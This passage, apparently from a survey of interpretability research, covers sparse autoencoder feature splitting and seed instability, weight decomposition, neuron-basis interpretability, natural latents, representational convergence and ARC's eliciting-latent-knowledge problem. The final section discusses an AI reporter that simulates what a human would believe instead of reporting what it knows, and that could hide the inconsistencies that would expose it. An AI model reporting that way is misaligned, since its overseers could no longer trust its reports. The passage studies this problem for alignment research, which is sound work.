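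Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". Both apply to "lion", but using both increases the penalty. Training can reduce the loss by tilting the "lion" entry so that it also covers the first letter, just as "blue square" covered both colour and shape. The "starts with L" entry then responds to "lemon" and "ladder" but not to "lion". Anyone relying on that entry would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the first letter of "lion".

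### The same data from a different starting point

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each on a layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's initial weights. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible, once by encoder weights and once by direction. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

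By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched entries had a recognizable meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict quite accurately when the entry would be active, but the entry had a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other dictionary. Unmatched entries were harder to describe on average, and the rarest entries were usually unmatched, although many common ones were unmatched too.

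The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders that penalize the sum of the strengths agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of that kind for GPT-2 found that over 90% of entries were shared. The low figures therefore don't apply to every sparse autoencoder. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less than small ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if larger dictionaries were approaching a single correct list.

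### Three different conclusions

People have drawn at least three conclusions from results like these, and they are easy to confuse:

- The model has no privileged concepts, so any list of its features is partly the researcher's choice.
- The model has privileged concepts, but sparse autoencoders miss some of them.
- The model has privileged concepts at several levels of detail at once, such as "scientist" and "Einstein", and each dictionary captures some of them.

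The disagreement between seeds shows most directly that the method misses features, since each run's dictionary lacks clear entries that appear in another's. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many low points where training can settle. That could happen even if the model had a definite list of features, so the disagreement doesn't show that no such list exists.

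The matching procedure may also miss some agreement. Some language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, which lies in a plane. One dictionary might cover that plane with three evenly spaced directions, and another with three directions halfway between those. Each direction would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.5, so the dictionaries would share no entries for the plane they both cover. Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others in which larger subspaces, like this plane, recurred from run to run. The concept that passes the recurrence test may therefore be the plane rather than any direction in it.

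The comparison of dictionary sizes better fits the idea that concepts exist at several levels, because coarse concepts such as "scientist" remain recognizable as parts of finer ones. Paulo and Belrose favour a similar view, in which one can divide activation space into categories and then subdivide those. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

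But an entry such as "blue square" could also be a by-product of the sparsity penalty. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries needs two to describe each coloured shape, while a dictionary of nine needs only one. The larger dictionary would have a lower penalty even if the network handled colour and shape entirely separately. In that case, it would be wrong to treat the nine entries as a finer level of detail. An intervention could help distinguish the two possibilities. If the network handles colour separately, changing blue to red should affect later layers in the same way for squares and circles.

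Reconstruction alone sometimes can't show whether there is one correct list of concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every blue object in the data were square and every square object blue, a dictionary would never need separate entries for "blue" and "square".

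### Training dictionaries to agree

One response is to build stability into training. Paulo and Belrose mention work by Samuel Marks and others, who improved TopK autoencoders by training two at once from different seeds and forcing them to align. For vision models, Thomas Fel and others designed the Archetypal SAE, which keeps its entries stable by requiring each direction to be a blend of real activations. Matryoshka autoencoders, a response to splitting and absorption, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each small dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself, so a general entry can't depend on more specific ones to cover part of its concept.

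Such methods can make dictionaries more useful, but agreement between dictionaries is weaker evidence for one correct list when the training rule enforces it. A rule that every entry must be a single neuron would make all dictionaries agree perfectly, whatever the neurons did. The entries would still need to pass a test that the rule doesn't guarantee, such as whether they can be used to predict what happens when someone changes them.

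### Decomposing the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations a network produces, but not the weights that produce them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead. They express each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read from one direction in activation space and write to another. For each position in a text, their method looks for the smallest set of pieces that can produce the network's output.

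The method also requires that removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, not change the output much. Training includes an adversarial search for the combination whose removal changes the output most. The method therefore includes a version of the use test.

It also discourages splitting. Suppose the method replaced one piece with ten narrow copies for ten different contexts and marked only one as needed at a time. Some tests would leave several of the others switched on, and their combined effects would spoil the output and increase the loss. Sparse autoencoders aren't tested this way, because entries with a strength of 0 always stay off.

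Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in their main experiment, but the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does. The transcoders used nearly all their entries, regardless of how many they had. This suggests that much of the splitting in dictionaries comes from the training method rather than the model.

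The pieces still varied from one seed to another. When the researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run, the average similarity was 0.48 for the directions the pieces write to and 0.52 for those they read from, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate one layer at a time, reached 0.81. Since the method that depended less on size depended more on the seed, researchers can't treat the two kinds of stability as a single sign that they have found the right list.

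Bushnaq and colleagues think a range of decompositions may be equally faithful to the network. That would support the view that no single list is correct, much as several circuits could explain the same XOR network. But their decompositions are still imperfect, so some of the differences between them may be error. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8 to 12% of its training. The adversary could also change the output greatly if it searched long enough.

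### The return to neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. One reason to expect neurons to matter, whether or not people can understand them, is that the network applies its nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with 0, to each neuron separately. Neurons are therefore part of how the network computes, while the directions in a dictionary are added by researchers. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

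In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped publish an early example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store the concept of a car among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car from those dog neurons.

The essay also gives rough figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4%. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one concept expanding,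 but someone who saw only the first and last stages might count two unrelated jobs.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or part of a word through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to 0 increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted values predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored. Predicting a neuron's effect in this way is stronger evidence than finding a plausible label for it. The researchers accept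 that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, but it contributes "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. A single neuron is therefore often too small a unit to explain how a model recalls a fact.

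Other researchers still find neurons hard to interpret individually. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept respond to others, though usually at different strengths. This may be partly compatible with the Goodfire results, in which Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when it activates unusually strongly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, maintain that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context. They add that even with a perfect list of features, some connections that the model doesn't need would still appear in the weights, because the connections between features pass through a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

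inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number it had to keep for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that listed them all would do badly on the length test, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The study doesn't test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

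The case for neurons also leaves out the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results and through which layers communicate. Its activations aren't neurons in this sense. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons, partly because the weight decomposition, which Linsefors helped to develop, found fewer pieces in the layers of neurons than there are neurons. If this is right, researchers may need something like a dictionary for the residual stream even if they can study the neurons directly. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on the residual stream, so a lack of superposition in the neurons wouldn't account for their results.

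Any one model has a fixed list of neurons, but how detailed that list is can depend on the model's size. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, except that the network itself has changed, not just the researcher's dictionary. Researchers may have to combine several neurons in the larger network to find the concept "car".

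## A biased coin and two observers: when different models must share a concept

Two dictionaries can describe the same network about equally well and still list different features. Similarly, two observers may predict the world equally well but explain it with different hidden quantities. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one observer's model must have a counterpart in the other's.

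### Two models of the same flips

Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone flip a coin 2,000 times. Alice assumes that the coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, called its bias, and that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bob's model doesn't include a bias. He counts heads and, after h heads in n flips, assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip.

Alice and Bob always make the same predictions. Bob gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Alice averages p² over every possible bias p and also gets 1/3. They also agree on every longer sequence, so no number of flips could favour one model over the other.

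A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model introduces to explain how observations are related. If we divide the flips into two batches of 1,000, the batches are related because 700 heads in the first makes about 700 likely in the second. Alice explains this by the coin's bias, while Bob explains it by the tally at the end of the first batch, which is all he needs from that batch to predict the second.

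### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, the parts of the data are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: we can still recover the latent if we leave out any one part of the data.

With two batches, redundancy means that either batch is enough by itself to estimate the bias. With more parts, the condition stated above is weaker than Wentworth and Lorell's definition. Single flips roughly satisfy the weaker condition, because leaving out one of 2,000 flips hardly affects our estimate. Wentworth and Lorell require each part to be enough by itself, which a single flip is not, so they group flips into large batches.

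Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can measure it from any small region. Once we know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one region barely help us predict those in a distant region.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes a toy language with a latent that meets both conditions exactly. A coin flip picks the topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen independently from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. Any one word reveals the topic, and the words are independent given the topic.

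### Why a rival model must contain it

The main theorem is that if another variable also makes the parts independent, it determines the natural latent. When the data can take only a limited number of values and both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. Fix a value of the rival variable. The parts are now independent, so any value that one part can still take may occur together with any values that the others can still take.
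2. Choose any two sets of data that are still possible, and turn one into the other by changing one part at a time. By step 1, every set along the way is possible too.
3. No single change affects the natural latent, because we can recover it from the parts that stayed the same.
4. The natural latent is therefore the same in all the data that this value of the rival variable allows. Anyone who knows the rival variable can work out the natural latent.

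In the toy language, suppose one value of a rival latent allowed both "cat, dog, cat" and "saw, hammer, saw". Because the words would be independent given the latent, that value would also allow "saw, dog, cat", which the language never produces. So every latent that makes the words independent must distinguish animals from tools, though it may also encode other information.

The theorem also applies in both directions between two natural latents of the same data, so each determines the other and they contain the same information, even if they look different.

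### The coin in numbers

The coin example is less exact, because 1,000 flips give only an estimate of the coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, while a flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess.

They consider whether the majority of the first batch landed heads, counting a tie as heads. The second batch usually has the same majority, so someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of cases where the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

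By the theorem, the bias must nearly determine the majority. Once we know the bias, the second batch gives us no further information about the first. For predicting the majority, knowing the bias is therefore as good as knowing both the bias and the second batch, which is at least as good as knowing the second batch alone. So the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and the actual amount is about 0.04.

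The general theorem gives a looser limit. If the rival variable leaves a dependence of ε₁ bits between the parts, and each part leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent, then the rival variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about that latent. For the coin, this limit is about 0.12 bits.

The majority is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. If we know only that most flips in the first batch landed heads, we can't tell whether to expect 600 or 900 heads in the second. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than 1 of those bits. The table compares the majority with three other candidates.

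| Latent | Uncertainty about it after seeing only the second batch (bits) | Dependence it leaves between the batches (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | Unlimited | 0 |
| Which of ten equal ranges contains the bias | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Majority in the first batch | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Number of heads in the first batch | 6.1 | 0 |

None of the four does well in both columns, so the bias is only approximately a natural latent. Dividing it into ten ranges is a compromise. Longer batches wouldn't remove the conflict, because they would also reveal finer differences in the bias.

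Alice's and Bob's models still correspond closely, although Bob has never used the concept of bias. If Bob's tally after the first batch is 650, the bias is almost certainly between 0.6 and 0.7. If the tally is 700, the bias could easily be on either side of 0.7. Specifying which of the ten ranges contains the bias takes 3.3 bits, and knowing Bob's tally leaves only 0.3 bits of uncertainty on average.

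### The nearest thing to an unavoidable lemma

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse: if Alice wants a latent that Bob's latent must determine, whichever mediating latent he uses, hers has to be a natural latent. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, because once the first batch is known, nothing about it remains uncertain and the two batches are trivially independent. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from the first batch alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second batch alone.

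This is probably the closest known counterpart in models to an unavoidable lemma. Even spacing and Boolos's set N both failed the necessity test. The theorem about natural latents is more like a result in reverse mathematics, which shows that every proof of a theorem over a given base theory needs assumptions at least as strong as a certain axiom. Here, the observers' shared predictions and their division of the data into parts serve as the base theory. Any model that explains how the parts are related must contain the natural latent's information, though possibly in another form. Similarly, a proof may use a different assumption equivalent to the axiom.

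In the calculator example, the imbalance was also unavoidable for a network that outputs the remainder, but only because the output determined it. A natural latent doesn't have to appear in any output.

Wentworth and Lorell think these results also help explain why systems would converge on natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information of any mediating latent, so a system with little room to store or pass on information would tend to keep it. It also contains all the information that is redundant across all the parts, so a system with unreliable inputs would tend to track it. These arguments about what training would favour are plausible, but they aren't part of the proof.

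### Concepts as well-filed notebooks

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives a related result, based on how much information must be retrieved to answer questions. Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks can store as much text as they like, but they want to fetch as little as possible.

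In Kirchner's toy language, each word takes 2 bits to specify, and one of those bits is the topic. Suppose each word has its own notebook and someone asks about the first two words. The clerk fetches 4 bits, although the two words contain only 3 bits of information together, because both notebooks include the topic. The clerk could instead keep a 1-bit notebook for the topic, tagged with all three words, and a 1-bit notebook for the remaining choice in each word. The same question then requires only 3 bits, and every other question also requires as few bits as possible. If the topic notebook is tagged only with the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to repeat the topic, and the clerk must again fetch 4 bits to answer the question about the first two words.

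Eisenstat proved that any two filing systems that require the least possible reading for every question must largely agree. For any set of words, the notebooks tagged with at least those words together contain the same information in both systems.

For a single natural latent, the two theories coincide. If we tag the latent with every part of the data and store the remaining details of each part separately, we can answer every question using as little information as possible. But condensation also covers concepts that concern only some of the data, such as the shape of one branch in a picture of a tree.

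The minimum number of bits is often unattainable. If someone asks about a single coin flip, the answer takes 1 bit, but the clerk also has to fetch the notebook about the bias, which takes 3.3 bits even if it records only which of ten ranges the bias falls in. Eisenstat therefore proposes a looser standard in *Research directions in condensation*, which requires only that a concept be recoverable from enough of the observations it concerns. When two systems meet this standard, their concepts should match one to one if they concern sufficiently different sets of observations. Otherwise, a few concepts in one system determine each concept in the other.

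Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, in which each step goes left or right with equal probability. One observer might summarize the walk by the position near the middle, then the positions near the middle of each half, and so on. Another might divide it at different points. Given either summary, the stretches between the chosen points are independent, but a position in one summary has no exact match in the other, so we can only estimate it from a few of the other's positions.

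Kirchner used retrieval cost to compare ways of extracting features from networks. In artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder's features came 86% of the way to the best possible score. In another test, the concept was which of 50 words a prompt began with. An older method, principal component analysis, did better than the autoencoder, which had used separate features for individual words such as "gym" and "pen". Kirchner hasn't yet tested Eisenstat's main claim, that two good filing systems agree, but suggests doing so with autoencoders trained from different seeds.

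### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem about natural latents requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the data. They needn't agree about anything else, but a person and an AI that predicts better may not meet even this requirement. In the online comments on *Natural Latents*, a defender of the theory accepts that the theorem doesn't allow for even small disagreements about predictions, though other versions of the theory partly avoid the problem.

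The observers must also divide the data into the same parts. Critics of Wentworth's earlier work on abstraction showed that whether a latent is natural can depend on this choice. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, and their exact positions vary slightly and independently, following bell curves of equal width. If the parts are the two positions, the side they are on is a natural latent, because either position reveals it. But the parts could instead be the average of the positions and the difference between them. These two quantities are independent, so there is no relationship for a latent to explain, and the side is no longer redundant because only the average reveals it.

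Wentworth answers that physics favours one division because things mostly affect their immediate surroundings, so variables that mix distant regions of space would be strange. The critics reply that physicists often use a centre of mass, which averages positions, even for a large number of particles. Locality probably rules out many odd divisions, but it is less clear how to apply it to text. Kirchner divided text by word position and found no useful shared concepts in random passages from the web, but this may only mean that word positions were the wrong parts to use.

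Some data have no good natural latent. Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. No exact natural latent exists, because only constants can be determined with certainty from either report alone, and a constant can't explain why the reports usually agree. Using the first report as the latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it given the second, while using a constant leaves 0.53 bits of dependence between the reports. Either error is about half of the 1 bit in a report.

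People may also care about things that the observations don't determine. For example, if a thief can make the camera's pictures look the same whether or not a diamond is still in its vault, then the diamond's presence is not redundant in those pictures.

Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find its counterpart in practice. The critics' example is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Bob's latent could be the result of applying such a function to Alice's. It would determine Alice's latent completely, but Alice would have no practical way to recover her latent from Bob's. Wentworth agreed that the theory didn't yet cover how a mind encodes its concepts.

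The theorem also doesn't show that Bob uses the counterpart, since it applies even if Bob only memorizes the first batch. Similarly, a network's first layer may contain enough information to work out everything the input reveals, including concepts that play no part in the network's output. This is also why Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps could find almost any algorithm in a network. A natural latent can therefore pass a version of the necessity test and still fail the use test.

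The critics also objected that the early theorems held only at infinite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but has no detectable effect in another galaxy, so a theory of what matters infinitely far away would leave it out. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection because it applies to any two parts of the data and gives explicit limits on the error.

### Whether separately trained models converge

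Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that most human concepts summarize the information in one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that many kinds of mind arrive at approximately the same concepts. Researchers have gathered indirect evidence on the second claim by measuring whether separately trained networks represent things similarly. These measurements compare whole sets of activations, so they don't identify a particular latent or show whether it meets the two conditions.

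In 2024, Huh and others proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision model's activation space. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted the neighbours the two lists shared. The overlap increased as the models became more capable.

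In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 captioned pictures. They found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. Larger models usually have wider layers, which on some measures raises the similarity even of unrelated activations. They also have more layers, and because researchers typically report the best match between any two layers, a close match by chance is more likely.

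To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions to find a threshold τ that chance scores rarely exceed. They replaced each score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s was below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.14. The table shows how strongly three similarity measures correlated with the language model's ability.

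| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The whole pattern of similarities among inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points fits onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Each input's ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart things are. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

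Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can hide wider agreement, because the threshold for the best match between layers can also rise with model size. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a positive trend in CKA with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction after correction. They therefore leave open whether models converge on more than local neighbourhoods.

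The evidence from neighbours is also disputed. Koepke and others found that the overlap falls sharply when researchers use many more pictures without counting more neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale. The ten nearest of a million pictures are much more alike than the ten nearest of a thousand, so the test becomes stricter. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable in the cases they tested. This suggests that the models share broad groupings more than fine distinctions.

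*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for agreement on a larger scale with minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs by the shortest possible total length of links. Shi and colleagues found that different models' trees had links in common, but about 88% of these joined an input to its nearest neighbour. A minimum spanning tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, so the trees give little evidence of a shared global structure beyond the evidence from neighbours.

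The most negative result comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Networks with random weights had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained networks did (0.612). Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The study attributes the similarity to shared architecture and shared patterns in the training text, not to a common model of reality. The result for random networks shows that a high CKA alone is not evidence of shared concepts, but trained networks could be similar for a different reason. Random networks may score highly because they all leave the pattern of the input largely unchanged, while trained networks may have changed it in partly similar ways.

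## A diamond in a vault: what eliciting latent knowledge needs from the model's concepts

Even if a model contains a human concept, getting it to answer honestly about that concept is a separate problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that operates a vault, using sensors, locks and other machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The system uses a predictor, a network that takes a camera's recent images and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show next. It searches for plans whose predicted video people would approve of.

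Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Under one of them, someone might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one, so the video would look reassuring. The predictor can predict this video correctly only if its internal calculations somehow reflect the trick. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second network, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

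### Two reporters that fit the same labels

People can label only the cases they understand, such as those in which a weak AI operates the vault. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these labels:

- The direct translator finds whatever corresponds to the diamond in the predictor's calculations and reports on that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted video, and reports that belief.

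| Case | Used in training? | Is the diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind an obvious photograph | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture | No | No | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which people can't label correctly. The human simulator fits labels that contain mistakes better, because it copies the mistakes.

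In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system simulates the evaluator.

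The first result doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network. It also assumes that the people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so even a model with exactly our concept of a diamond could learn to report something else.

### How the diamond disappears from the model

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. Three rounds lead to the problem of ontology identification.

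First, the builder suggests asking a person to operate the vault, trick the camera and then label what happened. If there are 100 software flaws to exploit, an observer may not think of the one the operator used, so a reporter that simulates the observer will get some labels wrong. The breaker answers that the reporter could simulate a more careful observer, who checks all 100 flaws.

The builder then suggests using AI assistants to teach people more science so that they can label harder cases. But training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. In that case, the predictor could still rely on a fact that nobody understands, such as one about transistors.

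Finally, the builder suggests searching directly for the world model that would give people the best predictions, and having them adopt it. The breaker answers that this model may not include diamonds at all, in which case people could use it to predict the camera's images but not to say where the diamond is.

In a mild version of this mismatch, the predictor records what is at every position in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. A simple program could translate between the two. In a harder version, the predictor forecasts human behaviour from social patterns without representing anyone's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy calculations that people wouldn't recognize as concepts. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, since a predictor might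 also contain learning or planning processes that hold further hidden knowledge.

### Diamonds made of the wrong atoms

Christiano and colleagues describe de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) as the first account of the problem they know of. The paper is about an AI's goals. Designers may define an agent's goal in terms of the objects in its model of the world. If the agent later replaces that model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

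*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops the idea with an imaginary AI that has unlimited computing power and whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. It seems easy to define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But suppose the designers know nothing of nuclear physics and build the AI to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it encounters evidence of protons and electrons, its best remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating them. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer instead of in ours.

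We might avoid this mistake by using better physics, but we would still need to find the diamonds in the AI's model. According to Arbital, that problem will probably arise sooner, because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

A commenter on the article objects that the difficulty comes from defining diamonds by hand. If an AI learned what a word refers to from experience, its understanding of the word would probably change along with its understanding of physics. ARC's version largely avoids this objection because the reporter learns from labelled examples, but those examples then have to pick out the right concept.

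### Three premises about the diamond

Someone might hope that if "diamond" is a privileged concept, an honest reporter will be easy to train. That hope depends on three premises:

1. The predictor's computation passes through something that corresponds to the diamond.
2. People can single this thing out without labels for the hard cases.
3. Reading it is simpler than simulating a human.

The model without a concept of diamonds is a counterexample to the first premise. The theorem about natural latents would help if the data determined the diamond's location redundantly, but camera images alone may not. The predictor's calculations must still reflect the trick, so they may contain the information in scattered form. Christiano and colleagues note that extracting it could take a formula more complex than the predictor. A reporter that flexible could create the structure people were looking for,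 much as researchers using flexible alignment maps found algorithms in untrained networks.

The second premise can fail even if the first is true. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour may contain one feature for "the diamond is in the vault" and another for "a person thinks the diamond is in the vault". Both could recur across networks and affect the output, so both could be privileged. The two features have the same value on the easy cases.

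Christiano and colleagues suggest telling them apart by looking for odd patterns across many cases. Suppose a thief usually succeeds, but there is a 1% chance that the vault stops the theft and, independently, a 1% chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe. Some plans repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, so it assigns tampering a 49% chance under these plans, while people still think the chance is 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the predicted videos for these plans.

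| What the reporter says | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | Less than 1% |

The human simulator treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally good explanations of each reassuring video, and rarely reports both. The two are unrelated in this example, so it should report both about 6% of the time. Someone who noticed that it reports both less often than that could conclude that the reporter was simulating a person.

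The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that also looks for such gaps and adjusts its answers to hide them. It would need information about where people's beliefs are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human one might provide this. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model, hiding the gaps could take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this argument conclusive, and think some consistency check might still work.

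The third premise suggests adding a penalty in training that favours the direct translator. The report considers several.

| Penalize reporters that | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Are complex | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The translation grows with the predictor, but the model of human reasoning doesn't |
| Run slowly | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | In a huge predictor, just looking up the relevant quantities may take longer than simulating a person |
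| Use late stages of the calculation | The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it produces the video | It may work out what a person will believe even earlier |
| Would also suit other predictors | A translation suits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the plan and the video | A simulator could check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense answers for any other |

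For example, a thief might alter the camera so that it always shows the diamond, planning to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has altered the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so.

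These counterexamples show that the third premise could be false, not that it usually is. ARC wanted a method that would work however the predictor reasons, so one plausible failure was enough to reject an idea. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that such a method exists. The researchers found it most promising to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. ARC later developed this approach into a proposal based on explanations.

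### Extending a concept beyond the easy cases

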